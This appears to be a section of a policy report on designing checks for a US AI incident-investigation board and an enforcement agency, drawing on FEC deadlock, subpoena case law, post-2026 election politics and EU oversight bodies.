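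The FTC said it was looking into possible collusion in the advertising industry, according to Law360's *MEDIA MATTERS FOR AMERICA v. FEDERAL TRADE COMMISSION et al*. Media Matters sued over the agency's demand for information, and in August 2025 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan temporarily barred the FTC from enforcing it. She found that the agency had probably acted out of "retaliatory animus" towards constitutionally protected speech. In October the appeals court voted 2–1 to leave her order in place. Courts almost never stop an agency's demand before the agency has tried to enforce it, according to the Americans for Prosperity Foundation.

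After the appeals judges heard arguments in April 2026, the FTC tried to drop its appeal, and in May it settled. Media Matters (2026) announced that the FTC had withdrawn the demand, promised never to issue a similar one and confirmed in writing that the organisation was not a target of any investigation. Because of the settlement, the courts never made a final ruling on whether the FTC had retaliated. The attorneys general of Texas and Missouri had also opened investigations of Media Matters, and courts temporarily blocked both, according to ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*.

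The courts protected Media Matters, but it still spent almost a year fighting the FTC. It also had unusually good evidence of motive, because officials had talked publicly about pursuing "progressives" and "leftists". Officials who kept their motives to themselves would be much harder to stop.

A developer may find it harder to win such a case, because a government can usually point to a real safety concern. In Anthropic's challenge to its blacklisting, a district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, but a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the blacklisting in September. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

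### Investigations after the 2026 elections

The November 2026 elections gave many politicians a reason to investigate AI companies. Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, so from 3 January they will chair the committees that issue subpoenas. In an NBC exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. This included 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans, according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*.

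Senator Ed Markey, who wrote one of the bills for a neutral cyber board, joked on election night about having to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. He was replying to a suggestion of televised trials for technology executives, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants the heads of AI companies to testify under oath. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who is due to chair the Senate Banking Committee, told companies that cheat families and investors to expect serious investigations, but she didn't name any, according to *US Democrats plan probes of Elon Musk, Stephen Miller, corporate America* (The Straits Times).

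Congress has good reason to question developers, since it has to decide what the law should be. But its members also compete for attention, which shifts quickly. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about what they plan to investigate. In late November these mostly concerned Nvidia and its chip exports to China, after a scandal involving its chief executive. The Hugging Face attack was only four months old, and nobody outside OpenAI had yet established why the company's managers missed the early signs. A board with a legal duty to finish its cases would have kept working on that question.

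Party loyalties will also affect how people see any case. Musk, whose company xAI is a frontier developer, spent nearly half a billion dollars supporting Republicans in the midterms, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*. If a Democratic committee investigated a failure at xAI, his supporters could call it revenge even if the evidence was strong. Democrats could call it a favour if a board appointed by President Trump declined to investigate.

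State officials have similar incentives. Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, issued the state's August subpoena to OpenAI. In *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), his office announced an investigation into OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The office stated this conclusion two days before OpenAI and METR published their reports.

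Marshall's chief counsel, Katherine Robertson, was leading the investigation in September while running to succeed him. Knowles (2026), in *Katherine Robertson*, reports that she said on television that OpenAI had not yet handed over everything the state wanted. She also argued that attorneys general can act faster than Congress, and Alabama did send its subpoena before any congressional committee held a hearing on the attack. But a candidate gains more from a public fight with an unpopular company than from concluding that the company broke no state law.

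OpenAI now has to answer many officials at once. In August, 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to it, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*. In October, eight state attorneys general sued it over alleged breaches of consumer-protection law, and the FTC subpoenaed it the next day (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Several House committees may soon demand answers too, because some of their incoming leaders oppose a single AI committee that would take over some of their work.

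Some of this duplication is useful, because if one investigator goes easy on a company, another may not. Arnold and Llerena's proposal to give a federal board priority would save developers from answering the same question many times, but if that board did nothing, its priority would shield the company from other investigators. The other agencies should therefore have to wait only while the board is actively investigating, and only for evidence that several people can't examine at once. They could copy all other evidence immediately.

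### A board that never opens a case

The pressure to leave AI companies alone may be even stronger than the pressure to pursue them. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), Trump regards the industry as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market, and he has encouraged it to police itself. In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with him that relies mostly on voluntary measures, such as safety audits. If he could dismiss board members at will, they would need some courage to open a case against one of those companies.

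Ordinary savers now have money at stake too. The analytics firm Intropic estimates that index funds could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year. On election night, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya said that the only thing that could sink the American economy was a collapse in AI investment. Members of an investigating body who believed this might postpone a case in what they saw as the public interest, leaving a dangerous model in use.

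A powerful company may also be able to get a case moved or slowed down without outsiders noticing. Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and a large customer of Nvidia, for suspected chip smuggling. Then Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and in late 2025 the department handed the case to the Justice Department, according to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues cite. A spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and giving a smuggling case to prosecutors can be proper. But the department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026, after weeks of press coverage. Nobody has shown that Nvidia's lawyers caused the delay. If the department had published a record of the contact and its reasons for transferring the case, outsiders could judge for themselves.

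Investigators may also avoid companies that could accuse them of retaliation. After losing to Media Matters, the FTC has good reason to write narrower demands, which is healthy. But Anthropic has fought the administration in court and told investors that its views on safety could provoke "disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). It could plausibly call almost any federal case against it retaliation. If that deterred investigators, a developer could gain some immunity by criticising the government. Clear rules for opening investigations would help, because a board could show that it had opened cases over the same kind of event at other companies.

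A board's silence would not keep a failure out of politics. In a recent poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast, and eight in ten thought it extremely or very important that the government keep it under human control (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). If no trusted investigator explains a failure to the public, others will. In November, for example, the homeland security secretary suggested that AI had caused a run of outages. Robertson told viewers that there were many reasons to be paranoid about technology companies, a claim that an attorney general can make more easily when nobody has published the facts.

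The eventual political response may also be cruder than what an investigator would have recommended. Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat newly elected to the Senate, wants to stop development of the most powerful AI systems. Whether or not he is right, legislators who don't know which safeguard failed can't require companies to fix it, and may have to choose between a general ban and doing nothing. A developer with good safeguards would lose more from a ban than from an investigation that confirmed its safeguards had worked.

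The harm from cases that nobody opens is much harder to measure. The SEC studies measure what investigated companies and their shareholders lose, but people hurt by a second accident may never learn that an investigation of the first could have prevented it. A board should therefore publish each year how many reports it received about each developer, how many led to an inquiry, and why it declined to investigate any serious ones. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers would soon notice if the board never investigated a particular one.

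### When to announce an investigation

The rule on announcements affects both dangers, because publicity hurts the company while secrecy hides a board's inaction. The table compares four possible rules.

| Rule | Main benefit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Always announce, starting with the preliminary inquiry | Outsiders can see whom the board investigates and whom it leaves alone | Weak cases hurt companies, so rivals and campaigners have more reason to file complaints |
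| Never announce before the final report | A company keeps its reputation if investigators find nothing | Insiders can trade on what they know, and nobody can tell whether the board is working |
| Announce at a fixed stage, such as the vote to open a full investigation | Investigators have already checked the evidence, and members have less control over the timing | The public may wait weeks after an incident |
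| Announce only to correct the record | The board can answer false reports without publicising every case | Someone who leaks a story can force an announcement, and the board decides which reports need correcting |

The NTSB usually announces an investigation into a major crash almost immediately. This does the airline little extra harm because the crash is already public. An AI board could do the same when an incident is already public, as the Hugging Face attack was. For a near miss that only the developer knows about, an early announcement would reveal the event itself and might discourage other companies from reporting theirs.

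Investigations are hard to keep completely secret. Coleman, Merkley and colleagues (2021) studied whether the SEC reveals its confidential investigations when it answers freedom-of-information requests. If the agency refuses to release files because doing so might interfere with law enforcement, an investor can guess that it is investigating. According to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026), the FTC had been investigating AI companies for months when the New York Post reported it, and the agency then confirmed the investigation but gave no details. The companies got bad publicity, but the public did not learn what the FTC was looking for.

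Correcting the record can also cause trouble. In July 2016 James Comey, the director of the FBI, publicly explained why he did not recommend charges over Hillary Clinton's use of a private email server. When agents found more emails that October, he felt obliged to tell Congress to avoid misleading anyone, and did so 11 days before the presidential election. Two days before the vote, he announced that the emails had not changed the FBI's conclusion, but many voters had heard about the reopened case first.

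An AI board should probably announce its investigations at a fixed stage. It could keep the preliminary inquiry confidential, unless the incident was already public, and announce the case when the members voted to open a full investigation. The inquiry's 30-day deadline would keep the secrecy short and leave members little room to time an announcement for an election. If the company is listed, the board should announce the decision after the stock market closes, so that all investors hear it at once.

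The board should make exceptions only to warn people about an immediate danger or to correct a serious falsehood, such as a developer's claim that the board had cleared it. Announcements should name the event and the question under investigation, and state that the board has reached no conclusion. Under these rules, Marshall's office would have had to leave out its remark about a complete lack of oversight.

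A board that announces a case should have to announce the end of the case within a few days of closing it, and as prominently as it announced the start. Media Matters had to sue to get the FTC to state in writing that Media Matters was not a target. If the press has reported a confidential inquiry, the company should be able to ask the board to confirm that the inquiry has closed.

Such a notice may not repair all the damage, since the share prices in Solomon's study suffered even when an investigation came to nothing. But investors may not have known how those investigations ended. The board can state in the notice that it did not find enough evidence to justify a full investigation, but it should not call the model safe, because a preliminary inquiry into one event can't establish that.

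## Holding the investigators to account

Investigators who can open a case without anyone's consent should still be accountable for how they conduct it. But whoever enforces a limit on an investigation also gains some control over it. If a president has to approve each extension, he can end a case that embarrasses him by refusing one. If a developer can challenge every demand in court, its lawyers can stretch a one-year case to five years. Legislators therefore have to choose carefully both what the checks are and who holds them.

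### Criteria, reasons and votes before a case opens

Investigators would find it harder to single out one company if they had to publish their criteria for choosing cases and give written reasons for opening or declining each one. The ROOT CAUSE Act would already require published criteria, and both measures take little effort. But a developer's lawyers might sue to stop any case that did not fit the criteria exactly. The law should let them raise that argument only when they challenge a particular demand for records, so that it cannot hold up the whole investigation.

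A board's voting rules affect how easily one party can control its investigations. A board like the one in Senator Markey's bill would have five members, three of them from the president's party. If three votes are enough to open a case, those three can investigate a developer the president dislikes and ignore one he favours, and the other two can only object. Requiring four votes would stop most partisan investigations, because the president's party would need at least one of the other members. But any two members could then block a case, and nobody would have a remedy for their refusal.

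Congress could let any two board members start a preliminary inquiry, even if the chief investigator had declined to. If staff then recommended a full investigation, the board could still refuse, but the members who voted no would have to publicly explain why. Two members with a grudge could misuse this right, so the law might limit them to three such inquiries a year.

Requiring an investigation after any listed event, such as the theft of a frontier model's weights, is stronger because no vote is needed. But the board would learn little from some of these investigations, and companies would argue about whether an event was on the list.

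| Opening rule | President's three members | Other two members | If the president dismisses the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes | Can open or block any case | Can do neither | The remaining three can open a case if they all agree |
| Four votes | Can block a case but not open one | Can block a case but not open one | Nobody can open a case |
| Four votes, and any two members can start a preliminary inquiry | Can block a full investigation but not a first look | Can force a first look and a public answer | No full investigations; any first look depends on the president's party |
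| Mandatory trigger for listed events, three votes for the rest | Can block only unlisted cases | Cannot open unlisted cases, but listed ones open anyway | Staff still open listed cases |

The last column matters because, since *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss members at will. The Congressional Research Service says a supermajority rule would usually give the minority party a say. But such a rule can make an agency slow, and a quorum requirement (a minimum number of members present) can leave it unable to act. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) has had both problems.

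### Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission

The Federal Election Commission enforces the rules on money in federal campaigns. It has six members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to open an investigation or impose a fine. One party's members therefore can't use the commission against the other party without at least one vote from outside their own.

This worked tolerably well for years. Holman and Winchester report in *Roiled in Partisan Deadlock, Federal Election Commission Is Failing* that members split on only nine of 1,036 votes on proposed enforcement actions in 2003 (0.9%), but on 132 of 386 in 2019 (34.2%). Both work for Public Citizen, which campaigns for stricter enforcement, but the Congressional Research Service found a similar pattern. Its *Deadlocked Votes Among Members of the Federal Election Commission* examined a newly appointed commission's first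 year, when about 13% of enforcement matters deadlocked, always along party lines.

Deadlock is not always a failure. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission Nomination Background* (2022) cites research showing that members agreed in most votes between 1990 and 2018, although deadlocks became more common after 2009. Defenders of the commission argue that Congress meant to require consensus and that people will disagree honestly about new or complicated cases, and many AI cases will be both.

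Members of an AI board would have weaker partisan motives than FEC commissioners, who judge politicians' fundraising. But if the board deadlocked as often as the FEC did in 2019, it would fail to open seven or eight of the 22 full investigations in the earlier example.

Reserving a seat for the other party does not guarantee opposition. *How the Federal Election Commission Went From Deadlock to Deregulation* (AllSides, 2024) describes how one Democrat began voting with the commission's three Republicans in 2024 to loosen limits on campaign money. Reformers have proposed a five-member commission with two members from each party and one independent (Shaw, 2020, *FEC Quorum Restored. Next Stop, Gridlock!*). This would prevent most ties, but the independent would often cast the deciding vote, and a president who could dismiss that person would have a strong influence over it.

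### When there are too few members to vote

Since 1 May 2025 the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has had fewer than the four members it needs to open a case. President Trump dismissed a Democrat that January, two Republicans resigned by the end of April, and a third left in October (Garrett, *Federal Election Commission*, 2025). Both remaining members are Democrats, but they are too few to use their majority. Trump named no nominees for more than nine months, according to NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026).

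In the 12 months before it lost its quorum, the commission closed 180 enforcement cases and imposed about $1 million in penalties. It has closed none since, and its backlog doubled in a year from 154 cases to 307, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026). Adav Noti, a former FEC lawyer who now runs a group that campaigns for enforcement, thinks candidates and donors have become bolder as a result.

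UA.News' *US election commission without a quorum for 19 months* reports that 95 cases are approaching the five-year limit for seeking penalties in court. The unresolved complaints include one against Trump and one against Elon Musk, who both deny wrongdoing. A rule requiring four votes therefore lets a president stop cases against himself and his allies by leaving seats empty.

The president can also empty a board quickly. In July 2026 Trump dismissed the two Democrats on the Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, and its last Republican resigned. The Senate had confirmed all three unanimously. The White House cited *Slaughter* as its authority, according to KBIA's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026).

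An AI board should therefore be able to continue basic work without a quorum. The FEC's staff still accept complaints and recommend what to do about them (Broussard, 2026, *Statement of Chair Shana M. Broussard on the One-Year Anniversary*). An AI board's staff would need more authority than that, and should be able to conduct preliminary inquiries, open cases on the mandatory list and order companies to preserve evidence.

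Congress would have to give the staff this authority explicitly. In 2010 the Supreme Court held that two members of the National Labor Relations Board could not decide cases when the law required three, which cast doubt on nearly 600 decisions. The fallback would also leave unelected staff running investigations with no board members above them, so they should not be able to open cases outside the list or publish a finding of cause until the board has members again.

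### Challenging a refusal to investigate

Campaign finance law has an unusual remedy for inaction. Someone whose complaint the Federal Election Commission (FEC) dismisses can ask a court to decide whether the dismissal was "contrary to law", as Judge Neomi Rao explained in *Citizens for Responsibility v. FEC*. If the court rules against the commission and it still does nothing, the person can sue the alleged offender directly.

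The members who block a case have found a way to avoid this. In 2021 the FEC split 3–3 on complaints about a Senate campaign. The three who voted no said they were using prosecutorial discretion in one of the matters, and mentioned the commission's backlog and the cost of investigating. In January 2024 an appeals court ruled that judges could not review that decision. The full court set the ruling aside that October to rehear the case, and the FEC lists no later decision.

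Several judges have objected to such rulings. Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, quoted their warning that half the commission could escape review just by mentioning discretion (CREW, 2021). The Republican Party's congressional campaign committees disagreed in a brief, arguing that the law requires four votes to enforce but not to dismiss, and that unchecked lawsuits by citizens would raise constitutional problems (NRSC and NRCC, 2025).

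Commissioners who want more enforcement can exploit deadlock too. Giffords, a gun-safety group, sued the FEC for failing to act on its complaints about the National Rifle Association (NRA), and won the right to sue NRA affiliates itself. In September 2026 an appeals court rejected the NRA's attempt to overturn that judgment, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *Giffords v. Federal Election Commission Opinion* (2026). The commission had voted on the complaints but deadlocked. Critics said the process had become a weapon against the NRA, partly because the commission had not disclosed matters that were still open. In its brief, CREW (2026) called this a legitimate response to commissioners working against enforcement.

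An AI board should publish each vote on a full investigation within a few days of taking it, so that neither side can hide a deadlock. Congress could also let victims ask a judge to order an investigation when an event is on the mandatory list. The judge would decide only whether the event happened and fits the list. Board members could not cite discretion as a defence, because they would have none over listed events. Letting victims sue the developer instead would be less useful, since the purpose is to find out what caused the failure, and a victim may not have the money or expertise to do that.

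Victims and legislators could petition for other investigations. Keating and colleagues suggest letting the chairs and senior minority members of the two congressional judiciary committees petition for a special counsel. The attorney general would have 21 days to appoint one or explain why not. An AI board could answer petitions on the same schedule. Legislators from both parties would always be able to petition, even if the president had dismissed every board member from the opposing party. Some legislators would petition for publicity, so each petition should have to identify an event and the published criterion that the event meets.

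### Judges and demands for records

Once a case is open, a judge can protect a company from demands that go beyond it. Under the usual test, from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), a judge should enforce an agency's demand for company documents if the agency has authority to ask, the demand is not too vague and the documents are reasonably relevant. In that case, the Federal Trade Commission wanted reports from salt companies on how they were complying with an order.

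An agency does not need evidence of wrongdoing before it demands a company's records. In a 1946 case about newspaper publishers' wage records, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Constitution's protection against unreasonable searches guards companies mainly against demands that are too broad or indefinite. Under *United States v. Powell*, a 1964 tax case, the government must also have a legitimate purpose, follow its own procedures and not already have the information. Judges must refuse to enforce a demand meant to harass someone or to pressure them in another dispute.

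Companies rarely prove a bad purpose. Sworn statements from officials can be enough for an agency to show that its demand meets the legal requirements (Mass Legal Services, *U.S. V. Comley*). But in 2026 two judges found bad motives in criminal investigations by the Justice Department. In March, Judge James Boasberg threw out subpoenas aimed at Jerome Powell, the Federal Reserve chair, who has no connection with the 1964 case. Boasberg found that their main purpose was to make Powell give in to the president or resign, and that the government had no evidence of a crime (Axios, *Subpoenas against Fed chair Powell tossed in a scathing opinion* (2026)). He refused to reconsider in April (Hill, *Judge Stands By Block Of DOJ Subpoenas In Powell Probe* (2026)).

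In the other case, Judge Patrick Schiltz blocked subpoenas that the Justice Department had issued to Minnesota's governor and other state officials on 20 January. In an order unsealed on 22 June, he found that the department mainly wanted to force them to help enforce immigration law and to punish them for refusing, according to the Associated Press (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's Office called the result "extremely rare" in *Court quashes DOJ's retaliatory subpoena of AG Ellison's Office* (2026). Like Media Matters, these officials had unusually strong evidence of motive.

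A narrow opening decision would help a company with less evidence. If a board opened a case only on the Hugging Face break-in, a judge applying *Morton Salt* could ask how OpenAI's political donations were relevant to the break-in.

A Supreme Court decision of 29 April 2026 lets some targets of investigations go to court earlier. In 2023, New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed the names of donors to First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious charity that opposes abortion. Lower courts said the charity could not sue in federal court until a state court ordered it to comply. All nine justices disagreed, because the subpoena could frighten donors away as soon as it arrived. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women’s Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) explains that the Court decided only that the charity could sue, not whether the subpoena was lawful. By then, the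 parties had spent more than two years on whether the charity could sue.

The decision helps developers less than it helps charities. It concerns the constitutional freedom of association, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that courts have yet to decide how it affects other rights. The decision probably wouldn't cover a state's demand for an AI agent's logs, but it might cover a demand for a developer's correspondence with advocacy groups or for the names of a nonprofit research group's donors.

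Developers could use these rights to delay a case. The Minnesota dispute took five months, almost half the year an AI board should allow for a full investigation. Congress could require a judge to rule on a challenge within 14 days. Meanwhile, the company would have to preserve the disputed records and give the court a sealed copy. It should have to give the board everything it had not challenged. If the company lost, the board would get the disputed records the same day.

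### Limits on scope, time and money

An investigation can start fairly and then become a search for anything damaging, so investigators should need a new vote by the members to widen a case. Keating and colleagues would give that decision to judges. A judge has no reason to protect a case that a member favors, but would be slow to understand why two AI incidents might share a cause. Members can decide faster, and the company can still go to court if the investigators ask for irrelevant records.

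A time limit works best when an investigation ends unless someone renews it. An independent counsel's office stayed open unless the judges reviewing it closed it, and Barrett kept his open for years after Cisneros pleaded guilty. An AI board could authorise each full investigation for a year, and then for six months at a time if a majority voted publicly to continue. Members who wanted an extension would have to say what questions remained and why the answers were worth the money.

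Keating and colleagues oppose fixed end dates for investigations because witnesses and suspects could stall until time ran out. The clock should therefore stop while a company is withholding records or fighting a demand in court. It should also stop when the board has no quorum. Otherwise, a president could dismiss enough members to let every open case expire. If the members let a case lapse, staff should still publish the facts they have established, with the usual protection for secrets, so that neither the company nor its allies on the board can suppress those facts by waiting.

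Budget limits give investigators a reason to drop weak lines of inquiry. An average full investigation would cost about $1.8 million, including overheads, if it had the NTSB's staffing levels and costs and METR's computing needs. A board could give each case a budget of that size and require a vote to exceed it.

But anyone who controls the budget can stall a case by cutting its funding, without openly closing it. Keating and colleagues would require regular reports to Congress on a special counsel's budget so that cuts were visible. Congress should give an AI board's members, not the White House, control over the budget for each case, and arrange for basic spending to continue without a quorum. Without a quorum, the FEC could not approve its 2027 budget request, so its staff sent Congress a draft.

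A company could abuse recusal rules by demanding that hostile members stand aside. If a five-member board needs four votes to open a case, two recusals would make that impossible. The law should base the number of votes required on how many members are eligible to take part, and have the board's ethics official decide recusal disputes within a week. The company could submit evidence of a conflict of interest but could not veto anyone.

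### Reasons, replies and legal costs

When a case ends, the board should publish its reasons. A short explanation discourages members from dropping a case as a favour and lets a cleared company show customers that the case is over, but a long one can hurt people who never get a trial, as happened to Edwin Meese. A safety board should explain what it learned about the failure without speculating about crimes. An enforcement agency that brings no charges should explain why it stopped without airing its suspicions.

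A right of reply protects a company from errors, but it can also delay a report. British public inquiries usually warn the people they intend to criticise and let them respond before publication. Critics blamed this practice for some of the delay to the inquiry into the Iraq war, which took seven years to report. Two weeks to reply would be enough in most AI cases, because the company would already have checked the factual record. The law should also limit the reply's length, and the company should not be able to change the board's conclusions.

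Repaying legal costs could compensate people caught up in a weak case. American law already lets some people and small organisations recover their lawyers' fees when the government's position in court was not substantially justified. Businesses generally qualify only if they have at most 500 employees and are worth at most $7 million. Those limits would exclude every frontier developer but might help a contractor that had built part of a test environment.

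The same approach makes sense for an AI board. A developer can afford its own lawyers, but an engineer who needs independent advice may not be able to. Congress could pay for modest legal help for witnesses from a separate fund, whatever the outcome of the case. If the board had to repay developers' legal costs from its own budget, a company could threaten it just by hiring expensive lawyers. One $10 million legal bill would use up about four-fifths of the $12.4 million annual budget estimated earlier for a small board.

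An enforcement agency is different because it can take a company to court. If a judge finds that the agency acted in bad faith, it should repay the company's reasonable costs up to a limit, even if the company is a large developer. Losing a case should not by itself require repayment, or the agency would bring only the easiest cases.

### Auditors and inspectors general

Auditors can look for favouritism that no single case would reveal. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, checked the independent counsels' spending but did not judge whether their cases were worth continuing. For an AI board, GAO could also read a sample of closed and declined cases to check whether the board applied its criteria consistently.

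The auditors would need to read the case files, because counting cases would not be enough to tell bias from chance. Suppose one developer accounts for a third of the serious incidents, and the board opens six full investigations in a year. Even if the board chose fairly, there would be about a 10% chance that four or more of the six concerned that developer. The auditors should see only the files of finished cases, because auditing an open case could reveal the investigators' plans or frighten them into dropping it.

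Inspectors general report to Congress as well as to their agency's head, and they can keep working when the agency cannot. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) Office of the Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) covers October 2025 to March 2026, when the commission had no quorum. In another report, published by the FEC, the office warned that having fewer than four members significantly impaired the commission's work, but it had no power to appoint new ones.

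Presidents can also remove many inspectors general, as Trump did in January 2025. A judge found those dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, because Trump could have given Congress the required 30 days' notice and dismissed them again. A president who chose an AI board's inspector general could use that person to harass the investigators during a sensitive case.

If the board chose the inspector itself, as the FEC does, the president would have less influence, but the inspector might be reluctant to criticise the people who hired her. As a compromise, the transportation department's inspector general can review the NTSB's finances, property and business operations, but not its findings about accidents. GAO, whose head the president cannot dismiss, could do this work for an AI board instead.

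### Hearings and expiry dates

Legislators should question the board's leaders in public at least once a year. They could ask about slow cases, cases the board declined and recommendations nobody has followed. But they might also use the hearing to demand a prosecution, protect a company in their state or extract confidential evidence, so questions about open cases should cover only the schedule and cost. The board should also publish any private contact from legislators about a case.

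Congress could go further and have the board's statute expire unless Congress votes to renew it. This would force Congress to review the board, which might otherwise drift from its purpose. The independent counsel law had such a clause, and Congress let the law expire after both parties had come to dislike it. But an expiry date also lets a small group kill a useful law by delaying a vote. In October 2025, for example, a law that encouraged companies to share information about cyber threats lapsed for about six weeks because Congress missed the renewal date during a government shutdown.

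A developer that expected the board to disappear would have good reason to stall. The board would also struggle to hire people in its final year. A formal review every five years would be safer than an expiry date for a body that cannot punish anyone. Congress could use the results to change the law, but the board would continue if Congress did nothing.

An expiry date is easier to justify for powers to fine companies or restrict their models. Congress should set the date at least a year before or after any presidential election and keep it separate from the annual budget. When the powers expire, open cases should get perhaps one more year to finish. The independent counsels had no such limit, and some continued for more than five years after the law authorizing them lapsed.

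### The Court of Justice and the Ombudsman in Europe

The AI Office needs checks too, because it can recommend heavy fines and is part of the European Commission, which imposes them. A developer can challenge a fine at the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. A challenge does not automatically suspend the Commission's decision, so the developer must still follow an order while it sues, unless it obtains a temporary suspension.

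This review is independent but slow. The Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for breaking competition law. The General Court upheld the fine, but the Court of Justice sent the case back, and the General Court then annulled the fine in 2022. The Court of Justice confirmed the annulment in 2024, fifteen years after the fine was imposed. Several generations of AI models would become obsolete in that time.

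European judges also check demands for information. In 2016 the Court of Justice annulled a set of these demands to cement companies because the Commission had explained its suspicions too vaguely. The AI Act requires the Commission to state the purpose of each demand, so developers will probably rely on that decision. Victims have a weaker position. They would probably find it hard to make the Commission open a case, because the Court has traditionally given it wide freedom to choose which complaints to pursue.

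Victims could complain to the European Ombudsman instead. The Ombudsman investigates poor administration by EU institutions and can inspect their files, including confidential ones. Anyone who lives in the EU can complain without paying or hiring a lawyer. The Ombudsman could ask why the AI Office had taken a year to answer a warning, or whether officials had met a developer privately. She cannot order the Commission to investigate, but it has to respond to her recommendations, and she can report a refusal to the European Parliament.

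The Ombudsman is also well protected from dismissal. The European Parliament elects her, and only the Court of Justice can dismiss her, at the Parliament's request, so the Commission cannot remove her for criticising it. An American president, by contrast, can remove many of the inspectors who examine his administration.

### Two packages of checks

A safety board and an enforcement agency need different checks because their mistakes do different kinds of harm. A board that opens a weak case wastes money and may hurt a company's reputation. An enforcement agency that opens one can also press the company to settle or ask a court to fine it. But if a board refuses a strong case, nobody may ever learn why a dangerous model failed. When an enforcement agency does nothing, victims and state officials may still be able to sue.

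| Check | Safety board | Enforcement agency |
|---|---|---|
| Vote to open | Three of five members; none for listed events; any two can start a preliminary inquiry | Three of five, including at least one from outside the president's party |
| Too few members | Staff continue open cases and start listed ones | No new cases; legal time limits stop running |
| Demands for records | A judge rules on challenges within 14 days | The same, with full rights for individual suspects |
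| Wider scope | A new vote and a written link to the event | The same vote as for opening, with notice to the company |
| Time limit | One year, renewable for six months at a time; facts published if the case lapses | One year, renewable; suspicions stay confidential if the case lapses |
| Legal costs | Separate fund for witnesses | The same fund, plus capped repayment after a finding of bad faith |
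| Outside review | GAO audits spending and closed cases | The same, plus an inspector general |
| Expiry | Five-year review, with no automatic expiry | Powers expire unless Congress renews them |

Requiring a cross-party vote at the enforcement agency has a precedent in an internal rule of the Federal Election Commission (FEC), under which a majority on certain motions does not count if all its votes come from one party. This requirement protects companies from a partisan case better than a simple majority does. But it also lets a president stop new cases by removing every member from the other party, so the agency should not be the only body able to establish the facts.

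The safety board's design allows a greater risk of unnecessary investigations. Because opening a case takes only a simple majority, the president's three members could still open one against a company he disliked. But they would first need a preliminary inquiry or a listed event, and a judge could refuse irrelevant demands. They could not impose a fine or offer to drop one in exchange for a favour.

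Even the best set of checks on the board depends on people outside it, since a president can dismiss members, Congress can withhold money, and a judge may take longer than the law allows. Giving every check to a single outsider would make it easy for that person to capture the board. Dividing the checks among members, staff, judges and congressional auditors would make capture harder, though it would cause some delay and duplication. The developer should be able to object at most stages, but no check should require its agreement.
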